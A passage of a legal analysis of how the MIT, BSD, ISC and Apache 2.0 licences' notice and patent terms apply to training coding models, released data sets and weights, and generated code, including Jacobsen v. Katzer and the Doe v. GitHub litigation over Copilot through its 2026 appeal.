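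BSD and ISC have no such threshold. Under those licences, a person who passes on a short excerpt can leave out the notice only if the excerpt contains too little protected expression to need a licence. MIT may therefore be stricter than BSD about private copies but more lenient about excerpts.

### One function, from repository to output

Suppose a programmer publishes a 3,000-line library under the MIT licence. One file contains a 60-line function that splits postal addresses into street, town and postcode. A header comment above the function gives the author's name, the year and the full licence text. A company wants to train a coding model on the file.

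The company collects the code by cloning the repository. The clone includes the header and the library's licence file, so the company meets the notice condition at this stage, even if the condition covers private copies.

When a cleaning script deletes the header, the company still owes no notice on Mitchell's reading, because nobody else receives the file. On the literal reading, the company breaches the condition unless it has kept the notice elsewhere with the data. The same holds for the copies the company makes during training, when its software loads the function and splits it into tokens. Under BSD, the company would owe nothing at either stage. Deleting the header could also lead to a claim under section 1202.

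**Releasing the data set.** The company then publishes its cleaned files. Because this gives the public copies of source code, all three licences require a notice. The company can't argue that 60 lines are too few to need one if the data set also contains most of the other files in the library.

The condition covers the author's copyright line as well as the permission text, so labelling the file "MIT" would not be enough. The company could probably satisfy the condition by putting the copyright line in a separate field for each file and supplying the licence text once. Anyone who republishes the data set has the same duty. The company also cannot put its own licence on the collection in place of the author's. Mitchell notes that people who pass on MIT code may charge for it, but may not pretend that it comes under another licence.

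If the company releases the model's weights to the public, it must include the licence notice for the function only if the weights contain a copy of that function, and whether they do is disputed. The company cannot easily tell which functions its model has memorised. It could publish the notices for all its training code with the weights, but that file might be enormous. The Open Source Initiative's *New licensing initiatives for AI training data* lists attribution among the difficulties of applying BSD, Apache and similar licences to training data.

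Suppose a customer asks the model for an address parser, and it produces 35 of the original function's 60 lines, including the author's unusual table of street abbreviations. If the whole library is for parsing addresses, those lines are probably a substantial portion of it, but if the function is one minor helper among many, the customer can fairly argue that the MIT licence requires no notice. The customer could not make that argument under the BSD or ISC licences.

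Both the company that runs the model and the customer who uses its output may have to include the licence notice. The company delivers the code to the customer, and Emanuilov and Margoni point out that output has to reach the user even when the model stays on the company's servers. They conclude that if the output reproduces part of a program, the original licence determines what may be done with it. The customer has no obligation while the code stays in-house, but must include the notice when shipping it in a product. Terms.law considers shipping it without notices non-compliant even if the training was lawful.

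The customer will often not know that a notice is due, because the model cannot trace a suggestion to the project it came from. Meeker recommends using scanning tools that compare generated code with known open-source projects. Her article appeared on the website of FOSSA, which sells licence-compliance software, but the advice is reasonable because such a comparison can help find the source.

OSnews, a technology news site, argued that a coding assistant violates the MIT and BSD licences unless it attaches the terms and copyright notice to every piece of code it completes. That goes beyond the licence texts, which require the notice for copies and redistributions, so nobody owes the author a notice if the model writes a different address function.

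Rothchild and Rothchild disagree and think even verbatim output would probably be fair use, since a short snippet is unlikely to replace the project it came from. They concede that the argument is weaker when the copied passage is long. Meeker, however, believes that even if training is fair use, this would probably not protect a user whose output is very similar to a licensed library.

### What follows from a missing notice

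The leading American case on breaking an open-source licence involved software for model trains. Robert Jacobsen ran a volunteer project whose program, DecoderPro, lets hobbyists program the chips that control their locomotives. He published it under the Artistic License, another open-source licence. Matthew Katzer's company sold a competing product and copied some of DecoderPro's files into it. The company's version left out the authors' names, the copyright notices, any reference to the licence file, where the files came from and a description of the changes.

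Katzer replied that he had a licence, as everyone did, and that its terms were only promises. If a licensee breaks a promise, the owner can normally sue only for breach of contract, but copying that ignores a condition falls outside the licence and can be infringement. The trial court agreed with Katzer, calling the licence "intentionally broad" and holding that leaving out the attribution could at most be a breach of contract.

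The Federal Circuit overturned that ruling in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). It noted that the Artistic License described its terms as conditions and granted permission "provided that" users met them, wording that usually creates a condition under California law. Distributing modified files without the notices was therefore outside the licence.

Katzer had also argued that an author who gives code away has no economic interest to protect. The court rejected this too. Notices lead users back to the original project, where some report problems or contribute improvements, and the court regarded that as an economic benefit. The same reasoning would help an author whose code a model reproduces without any notice, because users of the output never learn that the project exists.

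All three licences use similar language. BSD and ISC grant permission "provided that" users comply, and MIT does so "subject to the following conditions". A company that publishes the address function without its notice would therefore probably face a copyright claim, not just a contract claim. However, the Federal Circuit mainly hears patent appeals and took this case only because it also involved a patent. Its interpretation of Ninth Circuit law does not bind courts in California, although they may well follow it.

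A copyright claim is worth more to the author than a contract claim because contract damages for free software are hard to calculate. Both sides in *Jacobsen* admitted that calculating them might be impossible. Copyright makes it easier to get an injunction and, according to Brooks Pierce's *Federal Circuit Says "Open Source" Licenses Are Enforceable Under Copyright Law*, also allows the author to seek attorneys' fees and statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss.

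Many programmers would struggle to obtain these remedies. Mitchell explains that American owners must register their copyright before they sue. Those who register only after the infringement began generally can't recover statutory damages or attorneys' fees, and small open-source projects seldom register in advance. Courts can also refuse an injunction. When Jacobsen's case returned to the trial court, the judge refused a preliminary injunction in 2009 because he had not shown evidence of actual harm. The parties settled the following year.

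It is less clear whether a missing notice affects anything beyond the copies that lack it. Suppose the company keeps proper records during training and only later publishes a data set without notices. *Jacobsen* suggests that the publication infringes. An author might also argue that the company has lost its permission altogether, including for training, but the better view is that the training copies remain licensed. None of the three licences contains a clause that ends the permission after a breach, and the court in *Jacobsen* objected to how Katzer modified and distributed the files, not to the original download. The company could add the notices and publish the data set again, but it would still be liable for the copies it had already distributed without them.

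## The Apache License 2.0

The Apache License 2.0 is a permissive licence like MIT and BSD, but much longer because it defines its terms, grants patent rights and lists four duties for anyone who passes the code on. The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that runs more than 300 open-source projects including the Apache web server, released it in January 2004. In *Licence Profile*, a 2010 review of the text, Sinclair notes that its copyright grant follows the US Copyright Act's list of exclusive rights and is far less ambiguous than BSD's "redistribution and use". The copying and adapting involved in training fit this grant at least as well as they fit MIT's.

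### Source, Object and Derivative Works

The licence (full text in SPDX's *Apache License 2.0*) lets people reproduce and distribute a program "in Source or Object form". "Source" means the preferred form for making modifications, which for a program is the code that programmers edit. "Object" means "any form resulting from mechanical transformation or translation of a Source form", and the licence gives compiled code, generated documentation and conversions to other media types as examples.

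The licence defines "Object" form broadly enough that a model's weights might count as an Object form of the programs in the training data. If they do, the licence expressly permits anyone to publish them, and some of the four duties apply.

Training is mechanical, since software calculates the weights from the source files and nobody chooses them by hand. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi, 2024) describes the weights as a compressed version of the training set and the user's prompt as the key that unpacks part of it. A zip archive of a repository is surely an Object form, and on this view the weights are a kind of archive. The paper does not discuss the Apache License, however, and concludes that weights are more likely a derivative work than a copy, because the output usually differs from the training text.

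Their example also shows the limits of the comparison. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model they consider on more than 15 trillion tokens, which take up at least 255 trillion bits. The model's 70 billion weights hold about 1.1 trillion bits, so the training data is roughly 230 times larger than the model. No lossless compression method comes near that ratio on ordinary text, so the model must have discarded most of what it processed, although passages that recur often may survive intact.

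The opposing argument is that weights record statistical patterns and do not translate any one program. A binary could not exist without the program it was compiled from, whereas leaving one program out of the training set would barely change the weights. The English High Court reasoned similarly about Stable Diffusion, calling its weights "purely the product of the patterns and features" learnt in training (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). However, Getty Images has permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" (Tobitt, 2025).

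The statistical argument is convincing for most programs in a training set, but not for one that the model can reproduce. The U.S. Copyright Office compares memorised works to JPEG files, which contain a picture even though they store it as numerical coefficients. If software can recover a program's text from the weights, they fit reasonably well within the licence's phrase "conversions to other media types". The weights are therefore probably an Object form of the programs the model has memorised, but not of the others. To publish the weights, the developer needs no licence for those other programs, so the definition doesn't matter for them. A developer would gain little by arguing that the weights contain a copy in some third form, because the licence permits distribution only in Source or Object form.

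Under the licence, "Derivative Works" must be based on the original, and the changes must "represent, as a whole, an original work of authorship". Weights may not meet the second requirement. Franceschelli and colleagues regard it as an open question whether developers count as authors of the weights because they chose the data, algorithms and settings. The definition also excludes works that "remain separable from" the original, so a data set that stores thousands of programs side by side is probably not a derivative work of any of them. The definition determines when two of the four duties apply, although Sinclair thought it of little importance in a permissive licence.

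Many developers also use the Apache License for their own models. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 223 of the 500 top models carry it. Here the licensed work is the model itself, and its weights are arguably "Source", since people modify a model by training its weights further. However, *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports no consensus on whether standard open-source licences can govern weights at all. An Apache label on a model also does not mean that the code it was trained on was under the Apache License.

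### The four duties in section 4

Section 4 sets conditions for redistribution, so a company that keeps its training copies to itself has a clearer case than under MIT that it owes no notices. The duties cover different things:

| Duty | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| (a) Give recipients a copy of the licence | The program and its Derivative Works, in any form |
| (b) Mark changed files as changed | Modified files |
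| (c) Keep copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices | The Source form of Derivative Works |
| (d) Pass on the attribution notices in the NOTICE file | Derivative Works in any form, if the program came with a NOTICE file |

Suppose a company publishes a library for reading server logs, with 400 source files. The top folder contains the licence and a NOTICE file of a dozen lines, which names the company and credits a university for the date-parsing code. Each source file begins with a header that refers readers to the NOTICE file instead of naming the owner. The Apache Software Foundation uses such a header itself, for instance in the source of its *ASF CLA FAQ*. Anyone who copies only a source file with this header doesn't get the names in the NOTICE file.

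The publisher of a data set can easily meet the first duty by supplying one copy of the licence for all the Apache files. One copy is enough because the Apache text is the same for every project, whereas each MIT licence contains its own copyright line. Someone who releases weights can do the same. A programmer who ships generated code that reproduces part of the log library must include the licence text with the product, which is easy if they know where the code came from.

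Marking changes is more awkward. A cleaning script that deletes a header or masks an email address modifies the file, which must then "carry prominent notices" of the change. *Detecting and Fixing Violations of Modification Terms in Open Source Licenses* (2023), which compares 47 licences, distinguishes notices in each modified file, which Apache's wording calls for, from notices in a separate document. A publisher could add a comment to every changed file, but a model trained on the data would learn to write that comment. A "modified" column in the data set's table would be more sensible, although it is debatable whether the file would then "carry" the notice.

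The duty to mark modified files makes little sense for model weights, which are not an edited version of any source file. With generated code, the model may produce an altered version of a function from a logging library, and the user who pastes it into a product does not know there was an original to mark as changed.

The third duty, to keep existing notices, covers only the Source form. If weights are an Object form, like a compiled program, the duty does not apply to them. Generated code is in Source form, so if it adapts part of the library, the notices for that part must stay with it.

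A data set also contains source code, but the licence's duties to keep notices and pass on the NOTICE file may not cover a file that has only lost its header. Those duties apply only to Derivative Works, and such a file is arguably not one, because deleting a header is not original authorship. A court would probably resist that reading, since someone who strips out names would have lighter duties than someone who improves the code.

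Under the fourth duty, the distributor can put the NOTICE text in a NOTICE file, in the source or documentation, or on a screen where the software normally displays such notices. The distributor may leave out notices that do not concern any part of the distributed work. This is manageable for the log library, where someone adapting the code has to keep the university's credit only if they use the date parser.

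Preserving NOTICE files becomes much harder across millions of repositories. A pipeline that selects files by programming language discards them, because they are plain text. The publisher could collect them separately, and a million NOTICE files of two kilobytes each would take up only two gigabytes. But they have no fixed format, so software can't reliably match each credit to a source file, and the publisher would have to include them all.

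Removing duplicates causes a worse problem. If the date parser appears in 300 repositories, the pipeline may keep only one copy, perhaps from a project whose maintainers never passed on the university's credit. The publisher could then reproduce every NOTICE file in its collection and still not credit the university.

The repository's licence file does not always cover every file either. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *Frequent Questions about Apache Licensing*, some files in the Foundation's own repositories come from outside projects and keep their original licences, so a publisher who labels every file in such a repository "Apache 2.0" mislabels some of them.

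Someone who releases weights could include the two gigabytes of notices as documentation, but nearly all of them would concern code that the model cannot reproduce, and recipients could not tell which ones were relevant. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports on a family of models whose developers instead publish the weights under Apache 2.0, along with a collection of fine-tuning data in which each component keeps its source licence. They do not claim that their practices are legally sufficient.

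As under the MIT licence, a user of generated code seldom knows which project's notices to pass on. The Foundation's FAQ says that rewritten Apache code is still based on the original "even if you change every single line", and that failing to acknowledge this "would be stealing". Under US copyright law, however, a derivative work infringes only if it is substantially similar to the original. The FAQ answer also concerns a programmer who edits an Apache file, so it is a poor guide to a model that trains on thousands of log readers and then writes a different one.

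### The patent grant

Each contributor to an Apache project also grants a patent licence to "make, have made, use, offer to sell, sell, import, and otherwise transfer" the program. If a company contributes a compression routine and holds a patent on the method, this licence lets people run the program without infringing that patent. The patent licence covers only patents that the contribution necessarily infringes, alone or in combination with the program to which it was submitted.

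The patent grant does not cover patents that only later changes to the program would infringe. The Foundation's FAQ confirms that other people's later contributions do not extend a contributor's grant, although the grant does include relevant patents that the contributor acquires later. *The ambiguous scope of the Apache License 2.0 patent grant*, a February 2023 post to an Open Source Initiative mailing list, points out that the word "combination" could mean the act of combining or the result. On the second reading, the grant would cover the whole program as it stood when the contribution was submitted.

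As with the Unlicense, patents matter mainly when someone runs generated code, because a model that has memorised the compression routine does not compress anything. If the model reproduces the routine, the user has a good argument that the patent licence covers it as part of the original program. If the model writes a different routine that uses the same patented method, the user probably has no licence, because the grant covers "the Work" and not every program that does the same thing. Rewriting the code reduces the copyright risk but may leave the user without a patent licence.

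A developer who releases a model under the Apache License also grants a licence to patents that the model necessarily infringes, for instance on its architecture. Programmers whose code was used to train the model make no such grant for it, because the licence defines a contributor as someone who intentionally submitted work for inclusion.

The patent licence ends for anyone who files a lawsuit or counterclaim alleging that the program infringes a patent. Sinclair calls the clause simple and relatively strong, because it takes effect on the day of filing, with no period for resolving the dispute. The clause ends only "any patent licenses granted to You under this License for that Work", so the copyright licence continues, although Sinclair describes the clause as ending the Apache License for that user. A model developer that sued over the log library could still keep the library in its training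 set and publish models trained on it. It would risk a patent claim only if a contributor held a relevant patent and the developer also ran the library or generated code copied from it. The clause also applies to lawsuits by companies under common control with the developer, since the licence treats them as one legal entity.

The MIT and BSD grants mention neither copyright nor patents, and Sinclair explains that users must therefore infer from the rest of the text which rights are granted. Under these licences, as under the Unlicense, even someone who runs an exact copy of the compression routine would have to persuade a court that the author had granted an implied patent licence.

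### What the Apache Software Foundation has said

The Foundation has published advice on AI-generated contributions since 2023, but it does not appear to have said whether outsiders may train models on Apache-licensed code. Burch listed whether "you are even allowed to train" among the open problems in a talk at the Foundation's 2023 conference. The Foundation launched a Responsible AI Initiative in April 2026. Apache Software Foundation's *Best practices*, an unofficial draft from the initiative, lists guidance on generated code, copyright and the EU's AI Act, but no page about training on the Foundation's code.

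Two statements by the Apache Software Foundation suggest that the licence permits training. Its licensing FAQ says that the Foundation does not distinguish between personal, internal and commercial use. *Checking a Generative AI Tool's Terms of Use (Draft)* says that everyone who receives Apache-licensed code must be free to use it "for any purpose". Neither statement was written about training, and the Foundation speaks only for its own projects, not for the many other owners who use its licence.

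The Apache Software Foundation's advice on generated code has become more cautious. The June 2023 version of its *ASF Generative Tooling Guidance* accepted such code if the output contained no third-party material, or if the contributor had permission to use that material and followed its licence. Contributors could rely on code scanners, or on tools that flag output similar to their training data. The August 2026 version keeps these conditions but warns that many tools do not flag such output, and that scanners recognise only known open-source code.

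The revision also addresses the agreement that contributors sign, in which they promise that each contribution is their "original creation". Contributors can submit other people's work through a separate procedure, but they must give complete details of the source. The Foundation now considers that procedure impractical for AI output because those details are "generally not knowable". Contributors who later discover that a tool has reproduced code released under an incompatible licence must notify the Foundation.

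## The lawsuit over GitHub Copilot

In November 2022, programmers who had published open-source code on GitHub sued over Copilot, the coding assistant GitHub had launched the year before. Their case, *Doe v. GitHub*, has produced the most important American ruling so far on what an AI company owes authors who asked only for attribution. But no judge in the case has decided whether an open-source licence permits training, or whether training needs a licence.

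### The parties and the licences

The defendants are GitHub, Microsoft and several OpenAI companies. Microsoft bought GitHub for $7.5 billion in 2018 and invested $1 billion in OpenAI the next year. OpenAI developed Codex, a language model that writes code, and Copilot runs on a modified version of it. The programmers allege that the training data included "all available public GitHub repositories". They are suing anonymously, as Does 1 to 5, and want to represent a class of GitHub users in the same position.

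Doe 1 published code under the MIT licence and Doe 2 under version 3 of the GPL. GitHub suggests 13 licences to users who create a repository, and Mealey's *9th Circuit Accepts Appeal In GitHub DMCA AI Case* (2025) reported that both programmers say they published under licences from that list. Eleven of the 13 require attribution. Five of these are permissive (MIT, Apache 2.0, Boost and two BSD licences), and six are copyleft licences such as the GPL. The other two licences on the list are the Unlicense and CC0.

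Authors who chose the Unlicense or CC0 therefore have little to gain from the case, because leaving out a notice doesn't break their terms. Authors who published code without any licence have no terms to enforce and would have to sue for copyright infringement.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital rights group that supported the defendants, pointed out that the programmers never alleged that the generated code infringed copyright. The programmers relied instead on section 1202, which protects copyright management information.

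The plaintiffs probably chose section 1202 claims over infringement claims for several practical reasons. Few open-source authors have the registration they would need to sue for infringement, whereas courts have generally allowed section 1202 claims without it. An infringement claim would have let the defendants plead fair use directly. It would also have required the court to compare each programmer's code with particular outputs, which is hard to do for a large class. Section 1202 also provides statutory damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation.

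### What section 1202(b) forbids

Section 1202(b) prohibits three acts when done without the copyright owner's authorisation: intentionally removing or altering copyright management information, distributing such information knowing that someone has altered it, and distributing copies of a work knowing that someone has removed or altered the information. The person must also know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that the act will "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" an infringement. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), the Ninth Circuit required plaintiffs to show something like a pattern of conduct from which a court can infer that state of mind.

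When a company's cleaning script deletes the header from the MIT-licensed address parser, the company removes copyright management information from a copy that had it. If the trained model later writes the same function for a customer without the header, it is much less clear that anyone has removed that information, because the model generated the text one token at a time and no earlier version of the output had a header.

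Lawyers in the case call a claim about the cleaning script an "input" theory and a claim about the generated function an "output" theory. The programmers' complaint focused on output, and they later failed to get a ruling on training because of this focus.

### The rulings of 2023 and 2024

Judge Jon Tigar of the federal court in Northern California first ruled in May 2023. He held that the programmers could not seek damages, because their complaint gave no example of Copilot reproducing their own code. They could still seek an injunction, because they had plausibly described a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code in future. He let the contract claims and the main section 1202(b) claims continue. He reasoned that the alleged facts supported an inference that the companies had designed their programs to remove copyright management information from any licensed code they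 reproduced.

The programmers then prompted Copilot with their own code and included the results in an amended complaint. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Tigar's second ruling, describes some of these examples, with the code blacked out. Copilot completed a function by Doe 2 from its first few lines, producing what the complaint calls a nearly verbatim copy with a few "cosmetic" differences. When given one complete software test by Doe 5 and the name of the next, Copilot reproduced the second test verbatim.

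The companies objected that the programmers had manufactured their own injury, and that no ordinary user would type such prompts. Tigar answered that people can have standing to sue over an injury they deliberately brought on themselves, and cited a Supreme Court case that allowed a "tester" to sue. He let Does 1, 2 and 5 seek damages and left the amount for later. Does 3 and 4, who still had no examples of their own, could seek only an injunction.

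The amended complaint also gave the companies their best argument, because the programmers stated in it that Copilot's output was often a verbatim copy but "even more often it is a modification". Following several earlier district court decisions, Tigar held that section 1202(b) applies only if the copy without the information is identical to the original. He quoted passages in which the programmers called the output a variation of their code or its functional equivalent. He did not explain why Doe 5's verbatim test did not meet this standard.

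Tigar allowed one more attempt, then dismissed the section 1202(b) claims for good on 24 June 2024. That September he certified the question for immediate appeal, so that the Ninth Circuit could consider it before the rest of the case was over. It was one of the first AI questions that a district court had sent up in this way, according to Venable's *DMCA Question Certified for Appellate Court in Action Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Ninth Circuit accepted the appeal in December 2024. By then, the claims stood as follows:

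| Claim | Position at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Removing copyright management information, and distributing copies without it | Dismissed, on appeal |
| Breach of the open-source licences | Pending |
| Breach of contract by selling licensed code | Pending |
| Interference with business relations, unjust enrichment, negligence, and unfair competition based on them | Dismissed in January 2024 because copyright law displaces them |
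| Fraud, false designation of origin, privacy and other claims | Dismissed in May 2023 and left out of the amended complaint |

### The dispute over identical copies

The programmers' lawyers argued against the identical-copy rule in *Appellants' Opening Brief* (Saveri, Young, Butterick and colleagues, 2025). They pointed out that section 1202(b) does not contain the word "identical". In ordinary copyright law, a copy can infringe without being exact. They also cited district judges in Arizona, Texas and Washington, D.C., who had refused to require identical copies.

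Saveri and colleagues' most persuasive argument was that, if only an identical copy counted, wrongdoers could remove notices with impunity as long as they made "just one cosmetic change". Someone could take a whole program, delete the author's name, rename one variable and escape liability. This would be especially easy with code, because an automatic tool can rename every variable in a project without affecting what the program does.

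On appeal, the companies called the identicality requirement a strawman and argued that section 1202(b) requires someone to have removed or altered information on an existing work. On this view, a new work that never had a notice falls outside the statute, however similar it is to an older one. The programmers argued in their brief that this change of argument conceded that Tigar had been wrong, and that they should therefore win the appeal.

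The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World lists six briefs from outside groups in *Doe 1 v. Github*. One, from the Authors Guild and several publishers' associations, supported the programmers. Another, from an association of app developers, supported neither side. The other four supported the companies and came from technology trade groups, EFF and Public Knowledge (2025), the writers' organisation Authors Alliance (2025), and professors of intellectual property law.

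The two trade groups worried that section 1202 would become a second, broader copyright law. According to CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), they argued that the statute creates no duty to add notices to new works just because they resemble old ones. If it did, any resemblance between generated and existing code might lead to a claim, and people who create or share other digital content might also be at risk.

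That concern is partly justified. Borrowing only a technique doesn't require a notice, and if someone copies an author's protected expression, the author can sue for infringement. The court would then consider similarity, the licence and fair use. The programmers wanted section 1202 to provide some of the same protection without those limits. But infringement claims are of little practical use to authors who never registered their copyright, so a narrow reading of section 1202 leaves many of them without an effective remedy for missing attribution.

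### The Ninth Circuit's decision

The companies also argued that the programmers lacked standing because it was speculative that Copilot would ever reproduce their code for a real user. At the hearing in February 2026, the judges also questioned how likely that was, according to Courthouse News' *AI companies urge Ninth Circuit to make copyright decisions clear*. But in its opinion of 16 September, the court held that the programmers had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. The court did not need to settle at this stage how often models reproduce licensed code in practice, which is a question for experiments.

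The programmers lost on the statute. Writing for a three-judge panel in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Miller (2026) started from the complaint's own description of Copilot as a model that learns statistical patterns from billions of lines of code and produces the "most statistically likely completion" of a prompt. On that account, Miller reasoned, Copilot creates a new work that never contained the information, so it does not "remove or alter" information on a copy of an existing work.

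To succeed, a plaintiff has to show that the notice was removed or altered on a copy of an existing protected work. It isn't enough to allege that a similar or derivative work lacks the notice, "without facts showing its removal or alteration".

The Ninth Circuit's test differs from Tigar's, and neither side got everything it wanted. Suppose a company copies an MIT-licensed file, deletes the header and renames one variable. Under Tigar's identical-copy rule, the author would have no section 1202(b) claim. Under the Ninth Circuit's test the author may have one, because the company removed the header from an existing copy. If a model instead generates an exact copy of a function without its header, that might have been enough to show a removal under Tigar's rule, but after the appeal it is not enough by itself.

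Exact copying still matters as evidence. CCIA, which welcomed the decision, acknowledges that similarity between two works can be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice, and that generated code can lead to liability for copyright infringement or under section 1202. If a model reproduces 300 lines of a file, including the comments, but always leaves out the author's name, that might raise a reasonable suspicion that someone removed it. If the company had installed a filter to delete names from the output, that would be much stronger evidence.

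The reasoning also depends on how the tool produces its output. If a coding agent copies a function from a repository it has just opened and leaves out the header, the author can point to an existing copy from which the information disappeared, which the Does could not do. It would still be debatable whether copying only part of a file counts as removing a notice at its top, and the author would also have to prove the required knowledge.

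Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the decision on behalf of EFF as a win for internet users and programmers. Programmers who chose a permissive licence to receive credit may disagree. Their notice conditions remain enforceable, but under this decision an output that merely lacks a notice does not give them a section 1202(b) claim in the nine western states the Ninth Circuit covers, where many of the largest AI companies are based.

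### Notices removed before training

On appeal, the programmers also argued the input theory. In the introduction to their opening brief, they accuse the companies of copying users' code in full and removing the copyright management information to train Copilot. This argument avoids the difficulty with new works, because the training files are copies that originally had notices.

The companies replied that this theory was not before the court, and that a claim about past training was in any case moot. The judges declined to consider the theory because the programmers had forfeited it. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the programmers had not given enough notice that they wanted to pursue a theory about inputs. The decision therefore sets no precedent on whether deleting headers from training data breaks the law.

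Other courts have begun to rule on claims over removed copyright notices, mostly in favour of AI developers. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors accused Meta of removing copyright notices from books before training its Llama models on them. The judge, Chhabria (2025), let the claim proceed in March of that year, and the Does cited that ruling in their brief. In June he rejected the claim, because he had found that Meta's training was fair use and held that a company cannot intend to assist an infringement if what it intends to assist is lawful.

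The same argument should apply if the licence permits training, because the training copies then do not infringe. But the Does also argued that the companies knew, or should have known, that the deletion would help Copilot's *users* to infringe, because users would receive licensed code without its notices. *Kadrey*'s reasoning about lawful training does not fully answer this, since a customer who ships a long copied passage without a notice may infringe even if the training was lawful. An author who brought such a claim would still need evidence that the company foresaw such infringement.

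Intent is also hard to prove. A 3D artist accused Meta of stripping copyright information from 3D models of objects that it used for training. MLex's *Meta wins dismissal of AI training copyright suit, but amendment permitted* (2026) reports that Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in August because the artist had not alleged plausible facts about intent, and gave him 21 days to amend his claims. Breyer also held that the statute required a transfer to outsiders, and that moving files within the company did not meet this requirement. A developer who publishes a data set of files without their headers could not rely on the point about transfer, because publication transfers copies to others.

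One day after the GitHub decision appeared, Anthropic cited it against music publishers who had brought a claim under the same statute, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). The court had scheduled a hearing in the publishers' case for 21 October.

### The two contract claims

Two claims for breach of contract remain before Judge Tigar. One alleges that the companies broke the open-source licences, and the other that licensed code was sold. By early December 2026, neither a request for the Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal nor a new ruling by Tigar appears to have become public. The normal deadline for requesting a rehearing was 30 September. If the programmers made no such request, they have until 15 December to ask the Supreme Court to take the case, though the Court can extend that deadline.

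The contract claims might also move to another court. In his 2024 order, Tigar based his authority over the state-law claims on their connection with the federal ones. If no federal claim remains, he may keep the state-law claims or dismiss them so that the programmers can refile them in a California state court.

Under California law the programmers must prove that a contract existed, that they kept their side of it, that the companies broke it, and that the breach harmed them. The programmers say that anyone who uses open-source software enters into a contract on the terms of its licence. GitHub can hardly deny knowing those terms, since it recommends the licences and displays them beside the code. But knowing the terms doesn't amount to accepting them, and the companies could reply that they never needed to accept the licences because they relied on fair use or on GitHub's own terms of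 service.

A contract claim also needs a promise. As *Jacobsen v. Katzer* showed, open-source authors usually do better by arguing that a notice requirement is a condition, because copying without meeting a condition can be infringement. The Does, however, need the same words to create an enforceable contractual duty. A licence term can be both a condition and a promise, but the MIT licence's "subject to the following conditions" is not the most natural way to write a promise.

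To prove a breach, the plaintiffs must show that the companies omitted a notice when doing something for which the licence requires one. The companies' private training copies are a weak basis for this, since BSD and Apache require notices only on redistribution, and MIT probably does too. Copilot's output is a stronger basis, because Copilot delivers code to its users. Doe 1 would have to show that Copilot delivered a "substantial portion" of the MIT-licensed program. Other class members would have to prove different things because their licences are worded differently, which makes it harder to try all the claims together.

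Harm may be the hardest thing to prove, because the programmers gave their code away. California courts can award a nominal sum when a breach caused no measurable loss. Most of the programmers would benefit far more from an order requiring Copilot to provide attribution, but the companies would no doubt argue that a model cannot identify which project a suggestion came from.

### Whether copyright law displaces the contract claims

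Section 301 of the US Copyright Act bars, or "preempts", state-law claims that enforce rights equivalent to copyright. The Ninth Circuit applies a two-step test. A court first asks whether the claim concerns a kind of work that copyright covers, which includes software. It then asks whether the state-law right is equivalent to one of copyright's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. The claim survives if it has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

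Tigar used this test in January 2024 to dismiss most of the other state-law claims. The programmers had relied on *Altera v. Clear Logic*, a dispute between two chip companies. Altera's licence let customers use its software only to program Altera's chips. Clear Logic asked those customers for a file the software produced, and used it to make a competing chip. The Ninth Circuit held that copyright law did not displace Altera's claims, because the complaint was about how Clear Logic used the file, not about copying the software. Tigar thought the programmers were mainly complaining about copying and derivative works, which copyright law covers.

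Other judges have reached similar results in cases about AI training. In December 2025, a New York judge held that copyright law displaced the publisher Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim against OpenAI for training on its articles (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis' Copyright Lawsuit*, 2025). Barry Sookman (2025), a lawyer who analysed that ruling, also lists *Andersen v. Stability AI*, in which a California court dismissed for the same reason claims over the training of an image generator.

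Contract claims have a better chance. A contract binds only those who agree to it, whereas copyright binds everyone, so many courts treat the promise as an extra element that a copyright claim lacks. In *Artifex v. Hancom* (2017), a federal court in California refused to dismiss a contract claim based on the GPL, whose duty to release source code goes beyond what copyright law requires. A duty to name a program's author also goes beyond it, because the US exclusive rights in software do not include a right to credit. The companies did not raise this issue in their 2023 motions, which challenged six of the eight claims but not the contract claims.

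The defendants may still argue that the claim is copyright infringement under another name, and is therefore preempted by federal copyright law. This argument would be strongest if the programmers complained that training itself exceeded the licence, because that is an objection to copying without permission. It would be weaker if they complained only about missing attribution, but the case would then do little to clarify whether the licences allow training.

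*Reddit v. Anthropic* involves a different kind of contract, a website's user agreement. Reddit, a discussion site, sued in a California state court in 2025, alleging that Anthropic had scraped posts in breach of that agreement. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that the claims were really about copyright. In March 2026 a federal judge sent it back to the state court.

Reddit does not own the copyright in most of its users' posts and complains about how Anthropic used its service, so its claims are easier to separate from copyright than those of programmers who own the code and object to a tool that reproduces it. The order to return the case has limited weight as a precedent because it decided only which court should hear the dispute. Anthropic can probably still raise preemption as a defence.

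### What users permit under GitHub's terms of service

Everyone with a GitHub account accepts the company's terms of service, which give GitHub permission to use their content separately from any open-source licence. When Copilot launched, these terms let GitHub "store, archive, parse, and display" users' content and make incidental copies as necessary to provide its service, including "improving the Service over time". GitHub could also analyse the content on its servers. The permission has no notice condition and applies even to repositories without a licence.

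GitHub therefore has an argument that no other model developer can make. Its terms define the service broadly enough to include its software products, such as Copilot. On this reading, training Copilot counts as analysing users' code to improve the service, and it doesn't matter whether the code is under MIT, the GPL or no licence.

The permission covers only what is "necessary" to provide the service, and GitHub ran its site for more than a decade without Copilot. Rothchild and Rothchild suggested that a court might also limit it to functions that users already knew about. GitHub also states in the terms that it gets no right to sell users' content or to distribute it outside the service. The Does' second contract claim appears to rest on this promise.

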